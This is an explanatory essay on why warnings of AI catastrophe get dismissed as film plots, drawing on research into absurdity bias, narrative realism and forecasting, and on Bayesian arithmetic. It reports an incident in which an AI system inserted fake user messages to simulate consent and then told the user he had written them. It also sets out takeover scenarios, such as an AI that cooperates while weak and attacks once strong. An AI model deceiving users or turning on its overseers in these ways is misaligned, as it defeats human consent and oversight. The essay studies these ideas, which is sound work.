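# Why AI catastrophe stories get dismissed as science fiction, and whether the dismissal can be avoided

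## The objection that AI catastrophe is only a film plot

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that future systems could kill most or all of humanity, or permanently take control away from humans. They often present the warning as a catastrophe scenario, a step-by-step story of how this could happen. A common reply is that the story is only a film plot. The columnist Rich Lowry gave a version of this reply in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, published in The Patriot Post on September 14, 2026. He wrote that science fiction is sometimes prescient, but that this "doesn't mean that we are living in the plot of *The Terminator*".

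Lowry was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon's resignation post, which accused the leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A current Anthropic employee then put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10 percent. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had made a similar objection in July in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). He called the end of humanity "complete nonsense" and urged policymakers not to act on "science fiction".

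Many of the scenarios follow the same outline. An AI system starts to develop better AI, progress speeds up sharply (an "intelligence explosion"), and the resulting system turns against people, who are too slow to stop it. It must then act in the physical world. For R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), Steven Greenhut asked an AI agent for possible routes and lists them: lethal pathogens, the destruction of infrastructure, nuclear attack, and the manipulation of people into destroying one another. These scenarios concern future systems, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the judgement that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. It also collects estimates of the danger, which range from 99.99 percent (the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to "a lot less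 likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs). Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, says 10 to 20 percent and adds that anyone who offers such a number is guessing.

In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, the United States gives an AI system called Skynet control of its nuclear weapons. When Skynet becomes self-aware, people try to deactivate it. Skynet then sees humanity as a threat and uses the weapons to try to destroy it. Machines hunt the survivors, and Skynet sends a killer robot in human form back in time to murder the mother of the man who will lead the resistance. As in AI catastrophe scenarios, people build a system, lose control of it and fail to switch it off. But the scenarios don't depend on a robot assassin or time travel, and most don't depend on a machine becoming self-aware.

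Lowry's column also contains arguments about AI itself that don't depend on the films. Lowry finds it hard to see how a hostile AI would kill everyone, and thinks people could unplug or contain a system with no physical means of acting. Someone who says "it's a movie plot" may be using the phrase as shorthand for an argument like these or in place of an argument, and a listener often cannot tell which.

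### What sets the reply off

Science-fiction stigma is the loss of credibility that a claim or its speaker suffers by being associated with science fiction. The phrase is convenient, but it covers at least five triggers:

- The claim sounds absurd. Listeners judge it improbable because it is unlike what they are used to, which is the absurdity heuristic.
- The claim resembles a known film, whether or not it sounds absurd.
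- The text carries a fiction label, meaning information around it, such as the word "novel" on a cover, that tells readers it does not claim to be true.
- The story has a science-fiction setting, with robots, spacecraft or a distant future.
- The speaker looks foolish, or looks like the kind of person nobody should trust on the subject.

An account of AI can resemble a film without being labelled fiction or set in the future. Greenhut describes a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British group, which documents 1,664 real-world incidents in 2026 in which AI systems slipped out of their users' control. In one, a system inserted fake user messages into a conversation to simulate consent, then told the user that the user had written them. To Greenhut this reads like a scene from *Terminator* just before Skynet becomes self-aware, though the report is non-fiction about the present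 day. By contrast, a magazine short story about a payroll clerk whose office software starts approving its own requests would be labelled fiction, but its setting would be ordinary and it would recall no famous film.

AI catastrophe scenarios can sound absurd even when they don't come from films. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, the newspaper columnist Steinberg put the title question to Google's chatbot Gemini. Gemini replied that the scenarios people worry about generally don't look like *The Terminator*, and gave the example of the paperclip maximizer, a 2003 thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an AI told to make paperclips turns all matter, including people, into them. This example did not obviously make the danger sound more sensible, and Steinberg went on joking.

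Some critics object to the speaker. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) argues that people who work in AI "are not gurus", that most of their predictions have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. A second article by Ball, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity a story that the industry itself has imposed. Huang also suggested that some companies hope for regulation that suits them. Cutting every cinematic detail from a scenario would not answer this objection, because it concerns the speaker's track record and motive.

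Research on media audiences supports keeping at least some of the triggers apart. *Please Help Me; All I Want to Know Is* (Schreier, 2004) examines how people judged whether the horror film *The Blair Witch Project* was real. Schreier separates the type of product (fact, fiction or a hybrid), the plausibility of its content, and the realism of its presentation. The film illustrates the need for these distinctions because it was fiction about a witch, but it was shot to look like recovered amateur documentary footage, and some viewers had to ask whether it was real.

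### What the reply might damage

To find out whether the film comparison does harm, researchers have to choose what to measure. They could measure believed probability (how likely people think the catastrophe is), seriousness (whether people think the subject is fit for sober discussion), or attention (whether people read the warning, remember it and pass it on). They could also measure policy support (whether people back a policy such as a limit on AI development) or willingness to speak (whether people who are worried will say so in front of colleagues or voters).

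A warning can do well on one of these and badly on another. Coxon's post got enormous attention, but much of the comment was scornful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, yet he runs a company that develops the technology, so believing the risk is high need not lead someone to support stopping. Lowry argues that even people who take an alarmist view have a policy problem, because a deal with China to slow research could not be trusted. An official might also privately think the risk is considerable but keep quiet for fear of sounding like a film fan. A survey that asked only about probability would count that official as persuaded and would not show their reluctance to speak.

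### Realism, absorption and distance

Most of the relevant experiments come from research on stories in general, and they use three concepts that need defining.

Perceived realism is how far an audience judges a story to be possible, typical, factual and consistent. *Perceived Realism* (Cho, Shen and Wilson, 2014) analysed responses to messages on three topics and found these four dimensions and a fifth, the quality of the production. The definitions below follow *Stories in Action* (Walsh, Vaida and colleagues, 2023), a review of how stories affect people. The objections in the last column are illustrative.

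| Dimension | What the audience judges | A matching objection to an AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Whether the events could happen in the real world | Somebody would unplug it |
| Typicality | Whether the events fall within the audience's past experience | Nobody has lived through anything like this |
| Factuality | Whether the story portrays a specific real person or event | It has not happened |
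| Narrative consistency | Whether the parts cohere without contradiction | The AI is a genius in one scene and a fool in the next |
| Perceptual quality | Whether images, sound and other production convince | The video looks fake |

Cho and colleagues found that, of plausibility and typicality, only plausibility predicted emotional involvement and only typicality predicted identification with the characters. Consistency and quality predicted how well people rated the message. Each of these three responses in turn predicted attitudes. These data cannot show whether the pattern carries over to AI, but if it does, a scenario with no precedent in anyone's experience could still involve readers emotionally if they found its steps possible.

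A measure of plausibility can overlap with a measure of belief in the risk. In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, a study of moral dilemmas, participants rated on a six-point scale how probable it was that a dilemma "could possibly happen in real life". That question is sensible for a runaway trolley, but asking it about an AI scenario would come close to asking readers how likely they think the catastrophe is. A finding that "plausible" scenarios raise belief in the risk might then show little more than that readers had answered nearly the same question twice.

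Busselle and Bilandzic (2008), in *Fictionality and Perceived Realism in Experiencing Stories*, distinguish three reasons for finding a story unreal: someone invented it, it is unlike the actual world, or it is inconsistent with itself. They argue that invention alone does not disturb an audience. Readers build a mental model of the story's world, assuming it works like the real one unless the story indicates otherwise. When a detail doesn't fit that model, such as a police officer in 1960s East Berlin answering a mobile phone, readers stop building it and begin to criticise, and the story becomes less persuasive. On this account, Lowry's complaint about the missing mechanism is more damaging to a scenario than the word "fiction" would be. However, the account is a theory assembled from earlier research, and it mostly covers stories that people chose for entertainment.

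Audiences also judge fiction and non-fiction by different standards. *Cultivation and the Perceived Realism of Stories* (Busselle and Bilandzic, 2012) argues that they can fault non-fiction for being inaccurate or unrepresentative, but judge fiction more by whether events could plausibly happen that way. Some viewers object when a cowboy's six-shooter never runs out of bullets, but none of them mind that a Storm Trooper's blaster never runs out. An AI catastrophe scenario is hard to judge by either standard because its author means it as a claim about the real world, but nobody can check its events for accuracy while they lie in the future. Calling it a movie plot classifies it as fiction, which readers can enjoy without having to believe it.

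The second concept, transportation, is absorption in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, define it as a combination of imagery, emotion and focused attention. In their first experiment, with 97 participants, people who were more transported held beliefs closer to those the story implied. People who are more absorbed in a story also tend to find it more realistic, as did the 152 undergraduates in *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, who read about a gay man at a fraternity reunion. It is less clear whether realism leads to absorption or absorption to realism. Shen, Seung and colleagues (2017), in *The psychological mechanisms of persuasive impact from narrative communication*, showed 374 people television clips on sexual health and fitted a model to their answers that puts realism first. But a model of this type assumes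 the order of causes, and absorption in a story may equally well make it seem realistic.

Absorption in a story might make readers less likely to object that AI catastrophe is only a film plot, because it leaves them less attention for objections. The evidence is mixed. Shen and colleagues report that Green and Brock's absorbed readers marked fewer false notes in a text, that a 2010 experiment by Moyer-Gusé and Nabi found more counterarguments among absorbed viewers, and that a 2014 meta-analysis found fewer critical thoughts overall. These findings all concern people already absorbed in a story, and someone who hears "AI takeover" and says "Terminator" may never become absorbed.

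Psychological distance, the third concept, is how remote an event feels. *Climate Change From a Distance* includes the psychologists Trope and Liberman's description of it as a perception of when an event occurs, where, "to whom it occurs and whether it occurs". The four dimensions influence one another, but a warning can be near on one and far on another. The threat in Coxon's post, death for everyone, everywhere, "by the end of the decade", was about as close in time, place and person as a threat can be, but it still seemed unlikely to Lowry. The likelihood dimension is nearly the same thing as believed probability, so a study that reports an effect of "distance" on belief in AI risk needs to specify which dimension it changed.

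### The opposite charge against the films

Other writers hold that films make people more afraid of AI than they should be. In a passage that appears in Duck of Minerva's *Beyond robopocalypticism* (2013), Joshua Foust attributes part of the concern about autonomous weapons, "arguably", to American science fiction such as *The Terminator*, *Battlestar Galactica* and *The Matrix*. National Geographic traces the public's idea of uncontrollable machines to HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Both are claims about cultural history, and neither source measures how frightened people would have been without the films. Kaplan (2017), in *AI's PR Problem*, agreed that the fear was inflated but blamed the name "artificial intelligence", which Kaplan thought spooky, and a press that let stories about killer robots go unchallenged.

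The same person can make both charges. Huang dismisses the fear as science fiction, but he also complains, in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang*, that respected people have "done a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative". Lowry ends by warning readers not to scare themselves out of a transformative technology. If resembling a film reliably stopped people from believing in a risk, there would be little need to calm them down. The two charges are still compatible, because films might frighten some people and give others a reason to scoff, or they might make the same person pay more attention to the risk but take it less seriously. Lowry also sees *The Terminator* as a useful warning, since people who have seen how it ends are unlikely to be foolish enough to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

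An obvious experiment would give two groups the same warning and add a Terminator comparison for one of them. That group should rate the danger lower if the comparison discredits the warning, and higher if it inflates fear. An average difference of zero could mean that the comparison has no effect, or that it pushes different readers in opposite directions. Even a clear result would mainly test whether thinking of a film makes people discount a warning they are hearing. It would be weaker evidence on whether films inflate fear, because that claim is about the effect of watching them for decades, and both groups would already have done so.

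## When sounding absurd is evidence against a claim

People who call an AI catastrophe scenario absurd are using a rule of thumb that usually works. Someone who hears that a neighbour's dog has learned to drive can disbelieve it without investigating. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) calls this rule the absurdity heuristic, and argues that it becomes a bias only when people use it where it is unreliable or let it outweigh better information. Yudkowsky writes about AI risk, which listeners often call absurd, so he had a stake in this distinction.

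The representativeness heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. A person who hears about a shy, tidy lover of books guesses "librarian" because the description fits. Yudkowsky describes the absurdity heuristic as the mirror image of this habit. The less an outcome resembles what a process normally produces, the less likely it seems. People are right to find it absurd that an egg would unscramble itself or water would flow uphill. Yudkowsky's list of things that set off the reaction also includes thinking machines.

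Yudkowsky suspects that absurdity bothers people more when it would ruin a plan or suggests a swindle. For example, people would react more strongly to a man who asks for their wallet and promises that a little blue man will bring them gold than to one who only reports seeing a little blue man in the street. Yudkowsky offers no data, but if he is right, AI warnings are at a disadvantage whenever they come with a request for money or regulation, because listeners will suspect a trick.

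### Where the heuristic misleads

In the simplest cases where an impression of absurdity misleads, people know the laws that apply. Most objects fall when released, so a rising object sounds absurd. But anyone who knows why objects fall can work out that a helium balloon should rise, and how fast. Yudkowsky argues that the calculation should completely override the impression, although people may find the result hard to believe until they see the balloon rise.

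Evidence that falls short of a law can also deserve more weight than an impression. In Yudkowsky's example, studies show that extra medical spending has no net effect. Rejecting that result merely because "medicine cures" is absurdity bias, but rejecting it after finding a flaw in the studies is not.

The heuristic also misleads when surface regularities change, because it judges a claim by past experience. Yudkowsky thinks they usually do change over fifty years. Deeper regularities last longer. As far as Yudkowsky knows, no 20th-century event that would have seemed absurd in the 19th century broke conservation of energy, which physicists knew in 1850. A commenter replied that nuclear reactions do break the law in its 1850s form, and that physicists kept it by counting mass as a kind of energy. So even deep laws sometimes need revision, though much less often than everyday expectations do.

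Only some of this helps the people who warn about AI. No theory predicts an AI takeover the way physics predicts a balloon's ascent, so no calculation can override the impression that the idea is absurd. There is less rigorous evidence, including researchers' estimates and incidents in which users lost control of AI systems, but well-informed people disagree about how much it shows. The case that past patterns are changing is stronger, and recent forecasts of AI progress offer a way to check it.

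### The trial of Lee de Forest

Yudkowsky gives the example of the American inventor Lee de Forest, who stood trial for fraud in 1913 over the sale of stock in the Radio Telephone Company. Yudkowsky quotes an accusation that de Forest had promised to send the human voice across the Atlantic "before many years", and that these "absurd and deliberately misleading statements" had persuaded people to invest. Engineers sent a voice from Virginia to Paris in 1915, so the accuser seems to have mistaken a good prediction for fraud. *Electronics Pioneer Lee De Forest* (Levine, 1964) tells a similar story, in which an angry prosecutor called de Forest a charlatan for promoting a "worthless device", the Audion, which was the vacuum tube that led to radio, television and computers.

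Historically, this is a poor example of absurdity bias. White, in *Early Radio Industry Development (1897-1914)*, traces the line about the Atlantic to de Forest's autobiography and thinks de Forest probably reworded it. De Forest's actual promises had been much more specific. In August 1908 a newspaper reported that the link to Paris would be complete in a year. In November 1909 it was again supposedly close, and President Taft was to open it by touching a gold key. By the time of the trial, de Forest had been announcing imminent success for about six years.

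The prosecution was also largely about money. The New York Times' *Jury Told of Fraud in Radio Telephone* (1913) reports the opening address, in which the prosecutor alleged that the company's selling agent passed on only $5 per share after the price had risen to $30. The prosecutor said that the navy had found the company's radiotelephones useless on its ships, but that the defendants kept describing a flourishing business and paid 12 percent dividends from the proceeds of share sales. According to White, the jury acquitted de Forest on every count but one, on which it could not agree, and three other people were convicted.

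The eventual success depended partly on de Forest's invention but little on his company. *First Demonstration of Transatlantic Radiotelephony* (Millard, 2023) describes how AT&T bought the rights to the Audion and assigned about 25 researchers to make it a reliable amplifier. Their transmitter used 300 of the improved tubes. After several failures, engineers at the Eiffel Tower heard it on October 21, 1915, and replied by telegraph because their station could only receive. Public transatlantic telephone service by radio did not begin until 1927. An investor in 1909 was right to refuse the shares, but would have been wrong to think transatlantic radiotelephony impossible.

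Millard also reports that a voice had already crossed the Atlantic by accident, when an operator in Scotland overheard an engineer in Massachusetts giving instructions to a nearby station. Reginald Fessenden, the inventor who ran the experiments, did not announce it, so the public did not have the best evidence that the idea was not absurd.

In the same way, listeners may accept that AI could one day cause a catastrophe but still doubt the predicted date, or distrust a company that issues the warning while raising money.

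### Whether dismissal does worse than a coin toss

Yudkowsky draws a much stronger conclusion from history, that the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy" over the last few centuries. Maximum entropy here means complete ignorance, or even odds on a yes-or-no claim. In his view, people would have predicted the future better by giving every absurd-sounding claim a 50 percent chance than by dismissing it.

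A commenter objected that the supporting examples are "a highly self-selected sample". People remember the radio and the aeroplane because they worked. A fair test would include every claim that sounded absurd in 1900, but most of the failures are now obscure. White's history of radio records a few. Nikola Tesla said that his system would send the power of Niagara to the ends of the earth without wires. Guglielmo Marconi, who had already proved conventional wisdom wrong by signalling over long distances, predicted in 1912 that radio waves would carry heat, light and power. Many scientists rightly doubted both men's predictions.

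The comparison with a coin toss also depends on how much confidence the word "absurd" expresses. Forecasters can measure this with a logarithmic score, which charges a penalty of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability they gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who always says 50 percent pays exactly 1 point per claim. If "absurd" means 1 percent, the forecaster pays 0.0145 points for each claim that turns out false and 6.64 points for each that turns out true. When a fraction *f* of the claims comes true, the average penalty is

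6.64*f* + 0.0145(1 − *f*).

This is more than 1 point only when *f* is above about 15 percent. If "absurd" means 0.01 percent, each true claim adds a penalty of 13.29 points and the threshold falls to about 7.5 percent. The table gives the average penalty per claim; lower is better.

| Probability given to every claim | If 1 in 100 comes true | If 1 in 10 comes true | If 1 in 5 comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
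| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| 0.01% | 0.13 | 1.33 | 2.66 |

When one claim in ten comes true, a forecaster who gives every claim 10 percent does better than one who says 1 percent or one who says 50 percent. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay explained why 1 percent does badly. Saying 1 percent instead of 10 divides the probability given to the one true claim by ten. It raises the probability given to each false claim being false by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99 against 0.90), or about 2.4 over all nine.

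Yudkowsky doesn't say what share of absurd-sounding claims come true, so the strong conclusion is unproved. If calling a claim absurd means giving it a 1 percent chance, the conclusion requires more than about one in seven such claims to come true, which seems high once the ones that turned out false are counted too. The weaker point still holds, because confident dismissal has serious downsides even when it is usually correct.

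The commenter who complained of self-selection later distinguished two meanings of "absurd". Calling a claim absurd can mean that it is implausible on its surface, or that its probability is tiny, say below 0.1 percent. The commenter argued that surface implausibility is some evidence against a claim, but cannot by itself justify such a low probability when the claim is about the distant future. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of false predictions about technology sound absurd and 40 percent of true ones do. Learning that a prediction sounds absurd then halves its odds, so a prediction that started at 20 percent drops to 11 percent, which is still far above 0.1 percent. If true and false predictions sounded absurd equally often, sounding absurd would not be evidence either way.

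A history full of surprises also gives little support to any particular surprising claim. A person can give each of 100 strange predictions a 5 percent chance, bet against every one of them, and still expect five to come true. So someone can consistently expect a very strange future and doubt a given story about it, including one in which AI kills everyone.

### Where an argument can stop

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* that proper arguments depend on the same kind of judgement as calling something absurd, even though the latter looks lazy by comparison. Alexander had made fun of Neom, a Saudi development that was to include The Line, a skyscraper about 100 miles long. When a reader objected that he was relying on the absurdity heuristic, Alexander conceded that many people find his own belief in AI risk absurd.

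Alexander imagines a careful calculation showing that Neom would cost ten times its budget. The calculation holds only if the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. Research into Saudi construction costs could suggest that they can't, but only on the assumption that the country is not hiding some amazing building technology. Each answer depends on another assumption, so the arguer eventually has to treat some remaining possibility as too absurd to need refuting.

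For public writing, Alexander suggests stopping at the first level that the audience accepts. His readers already agreed that Neom was a bad idea, so he could stop at mockery. Mockery alone doesn't work when a writer claims to settle a disputed question. When Alexander was young, he read a book that claimed to prove extrasensory perception scientifically and went looking for rebuttals. He found only writers who laughed at the idea, which didn't help him learn what was wrong with the studies.

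AI catastrophe is a disputed question of this kind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both pioneers of the field, disagree widely about the danger, so anyone who answers "it's a movie plot" stops arguing well before the level at which informed opponents agree. The same standard applies to the people who write the scenarios. When Rich Lowry asks why nobody would simply unplug a hostile system, he is asking for the next level of the argument. Scenario writers who treat his question as too silly to answer make the same mistake as the writers who laughed at extrasensory perception.

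Alexander's judgement of Neom has held up so far. According to Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* (2026), the governor of the fund that owns Neom confirmed in April 2026 that The Line was no longer a priority, and two sources later said that Saudi Arabia had indefinitely shelved the Neom stadium. The governor denied that any project had been cancelled. Alexander mocked the plan before anyone knew how it would turn out, so Neom is a fairer test than de Forest's promise, but it is a single case. Financial pressure from the Iran war may explain the retreat just as well as engineering problems do.

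Someone thinking alone has no audience to tell them when an argument has gone far enough. Alexander suggests keeping a record of predictions, as part of what he calls "a mediocre answer". If events that a person rates at 1 percent happen a third of the time, they are dismissing things too early. He also recommends listening when a trusted person asks for a second look, and occasionally checking a belief that seems certain.

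His last suggestion is to ask why a claim came up at all. Nobody needs a reason to dismiss the guess that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058. But a government had staked $500 billion on Neom, so a sceptic needed to explain why. Alexander's explanation was that the ruler was a megalomaniac and his subjects were too frightened to object. He admits that this comes close to a fallacy he hates, in which people explain why an opponent holds a belief instead of showing that it is false. Philip Ball's charge that the AI industry imposed the story of human destruction has the same weakness. It may explain why companies talk about catastrophe, but it doesn't explain why critics with nothing to sell also worry about it, and it can't show that the danger isn't real.

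### Why AI risk sounds silly

A claim can put people off for reasons that have nothing to do with its probability. When researchers at Cambridge planned a project on threats to human survival, newspapers illustrated the story with red-eyed robot heads, and one headline announced a "Terminator centre". *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, uses the episode to describe a broader habit of dismissing messages on their surface features. It divides silliness into four kinds:

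- Epistemic silliness: the claim seems like nonsense, offends common sense or lacks credible experts.
- Practical silliness: nothing would change for the listener whether the claim was true or false.
- Social silliness: considering the claim would make the listener look foolish or link them to people of low status.
- Political silliness: the claim has few supporters, violates sacred values or seems harmful to discuss.

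The absurdity heuristic belongs mainly under epistemic silliness, the only kind that bears on whether a claim is true. The post argues that people seldom keep them apart, because silliness spreads by association. A serious claim that somebody has linked to a silly one looks silly too. (Whether a scenario's likeness to a film can itself be evidence is a separate question.)

The post also explains how AI risk came to be associated with science fiction. Reporters like a contrast, such as a staid old university worrying about wild future threats. They illustrate it with familiar images, so a story about machines out of control gets a picture of the Terminator, even when the researchers have explained that they mean something else. Other outlets copy the story and distort it further, and journalists learn about the subject from this coverage before writing the next story. This is a plausible account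 of one episode, but the post doesn't measure how the coverage affected readers.

It suggests that the effort people spend checking a claim should depend on how probable it seems beforehand, how much it would matter if true, and how much later effort the check could save. Most people would fund astronomers to study an asteroid that might hit the Earth if experts disagreed about the odds, but they would not fund a study of the risk from demon summoning. The post places AI closer to the asteroid because experts disagree about the risk from AI, and concludes that threats to human survival deserve some investigation even when they sound improbable.

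One problem with this rule is that the initial probability comes partly from the same intuition the check is supposed to test. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is as absurd as demons will see no reason to start checking. High stakes don't fully solve the problem, since a demon that could kill everyone would also matter a great deal. In the comments, the post's author considers ignoring any risk below one in seven billion a year, which would mean less than one expected death a year even if it threatened everyone then alive, but doubts that anyone can easily establish a probability that small. Even three independent arguments that are each 99.9 percent reliable would not be enough, because the chance that all three are wrong is still one in a billion, and a feeling that something is ridiculous is much weaker evidence than those arguments.

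The post considers several tactics for researchers who want to be heard and finds a drawback in each. A bland title such as "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" will avoid the robot pictures, but it won't interest the public or the people who award grants. Speaking only to important people fails because they are also prone to the heuristic and may be more sensitive than others to looking foolish. Researchers who play down everything radical may leave out the point of their work. The post prefers leading an audience slowly from one sensible proposition to the next, but admits that this doesn't fit into a sound bite and might take a lifetime. These are one writer's judgements and aren't based on experiments.

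### How absurd-sounding forecasts of AI have done

Forecasts of AI progress test the claim that surface regularities are changing. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored predictions against 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd calculates that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months.

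| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
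| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None by now |

Both of Todd's test-score forecasts were bolder than most. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in that scenario.

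The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few to predict such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027, which would earn a penalty of 3.8 points on the logarithmic score if the solution holds up. A forecaster who took "fantasy" to mean 1 percent would get a penalty of 6.6 points, and one who guessed 50 percent would get a penalty of 1.

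One event can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 7 percent chance should happen about one time in fourteen. The wider pattern is more informative, particularly because many of the forecasters gave numbers in advance, which partly avoids the self-selection in Yudkowsky's history. But the misses are not independent. Todd attributes much of his error to not knowing in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last. It did, which made many forecasts too low at once. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, however, may turn out too high.

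All of these forecasts are about what AI can do and how much money it earns, not about catastrophe. They weaken one reason for calling a catastrophe scenario absurd, which is that machines could not become so capable so soon. But they provide no evidence that a capable system would turn against people, or that it would succeed if it did.

A scenario needs all of these steps, so better evidence for one of them raises the total probability only in proportion. A sceptic might put the chance of sufficiently powerful AI arriving within a decade at 10 percent, and the chance of catastrophe if it does at 2 percent, which makes the scenario 0.2 percent likely. If Todd's results persuade the sceptic to raise the first number to 50 percent, the total rises to 1 percent. To go much higher, the sceptic would need a reason to raise the 2 percent, and test scores and revenue don't provide one.

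## Whether resemblance to fiction is evidence about AI risk

The absurdity heuristic counts against claims that are unfamiliar. Someone who answers an AI catastrophe scenario with "that's the plot of *The Terminator*" is objecting that the claim is familiar, and from the wrong place. Written out, the argument goes:

1. The scenario matches a film.
2. Filmmakers choose plots to entertain audiences, not to predict events.
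3. Therefore the scenario is improbable.

Whether a scenario matches a film depends on which features a critic compares. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and attacks without warning once it is strong enough. Wilks, a veteran AI researcher, finds it hard not to see HAL behind this scenario in his lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), because HAL also has no equals and has a goal unknown to the crew. But in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complains that films hide this kind of danger, because *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies that defeat humans after a long struggle, not a superintelligence that wins in an instant. Both comparisons are accurate, because the betrayal resembles a film but the speed of the victory doesn't.

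Filmmakers mostly don't aim to predict. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that storytellers can't express uncertainty even when they want to, because they have to pick one version of events. He illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent.

The conclusion still doesn't follow. If filmmakers ignore probability when they choose a plot, their choice isn't evidence about probability in either direction. A thermometer stuck at 30 degrees is useless, but that's no reason to think the temperature isn't 30. The argument also needs the premise that filmmakers tend to avoid real dangers. They don't seem to, since they have made thrillers about nuclear war, epidemics and asteroids.

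A more modest version of the argument holds. Most events in thrillers never happen, so someone who knows only that a claim is the plot of a thriller should start with a low estimate of its probability. But the resemblance is no reason to lower an estimate that already takes account of how AI systems behave, how fast they are improving and what researchers think of them.

### What a film does to the odds

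Bayes' rule shows how far the existence of a film should change someone's estimate:

odds after = odds before × (chance of such films if the risk is real ÷ chance of such films if it is not)

Suppose a reader gives AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Machines that turn on their makers are good entertainment, so studios would probably make films about them whether or not the danger was real. Suppose the chance of such films is 95 percent if the risk is real, because worried experts give screenwriters a little extra material, and 90 percent if it is not. Multiplying the reader's odds by the ratio of these two chances, about 1.06, raises the estimate to 10.5 percent. The table shows the results under other assumptions. All figures are illustrative.

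| Chance of such films if the risk is real | Chance if it is not | A 10% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 9% | 95% | 1% |

The film is a strong objection only if the last row is true. Studios would have to make films about rebellious machines almost always when the danger was imaginary and hardly ever when it was real. Nobody has offered a reason to believe that.

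### If the warnings came from the films

The argument is stronger when applied to the people who give the warnings. If they got the idea from science fiction, that explains why their warnings resemble the films, and their testimony may be weaker evidence than it seems. Wilks argues that science fiction helped to motivate *Superintelligence*, which did much to revive the idea of a dangerous superintelligence.

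Suppose experts would have a 50 percent chance of warning of catastrophe if the risk were real and a 10 percent chance if it were not. Their warning multiplies the odds that the risk is real by five, so a reader who started at 10 percent should move to about 36 percent. Suppose the reader then learns that the experts had all absorbed the idea from films and would have given the same warning whether or not the risk was real. The warning then carries no information, and the reader should return to 10 percent but go no lower, because an uninformative warning is not evidence against the risk. If the films had influenced the experts only partly, so that the chance of a false warning was 25 percent instead of 10, the reader should end up at about 18 percent.

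The discovery can push an estimate below 10 percent when that estimate already includes what the person has heard from experts, as many people's do. If expert testimony raised a reader's estimate fivefold to 10 percent, taking the testimony away leaves about 2 percent. So the argument can legitimately make someone much less worried, but it only takes them back to where they would have been without the warnings.

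Wilks offers little evidence of influence from fiction. He points to the likeness to HAL, to pictures of monsters and girls in Bostrom's book, and to what he calls "a boyhood attraction to monsters and scifi". Two people can describe the same danger without one having copied the other. A person can also come to a subject through novels and then find good reasons to take it seriously.

Wilks spends most of his lecture on better objections. He asks why a superintelligence that could override its programming would keep the same final goals forever, when humans change theirs. He also asks why several such systems would fight until one was left, since cooperation is often a mark of intelligence. He says Bostrom never explains where hostile values would come from, and that a machine might just as easily revere humanity, as people have worshipped their supposed creators. These objections don't depend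 on any resemblance to fiction, so Bostrom's defenders would have to answer them regardless. Wilks concludes only that superintelligence is very unlikely to arise in the way Bostrom imagines, not that AI is safe.

### What the early warnings drew on

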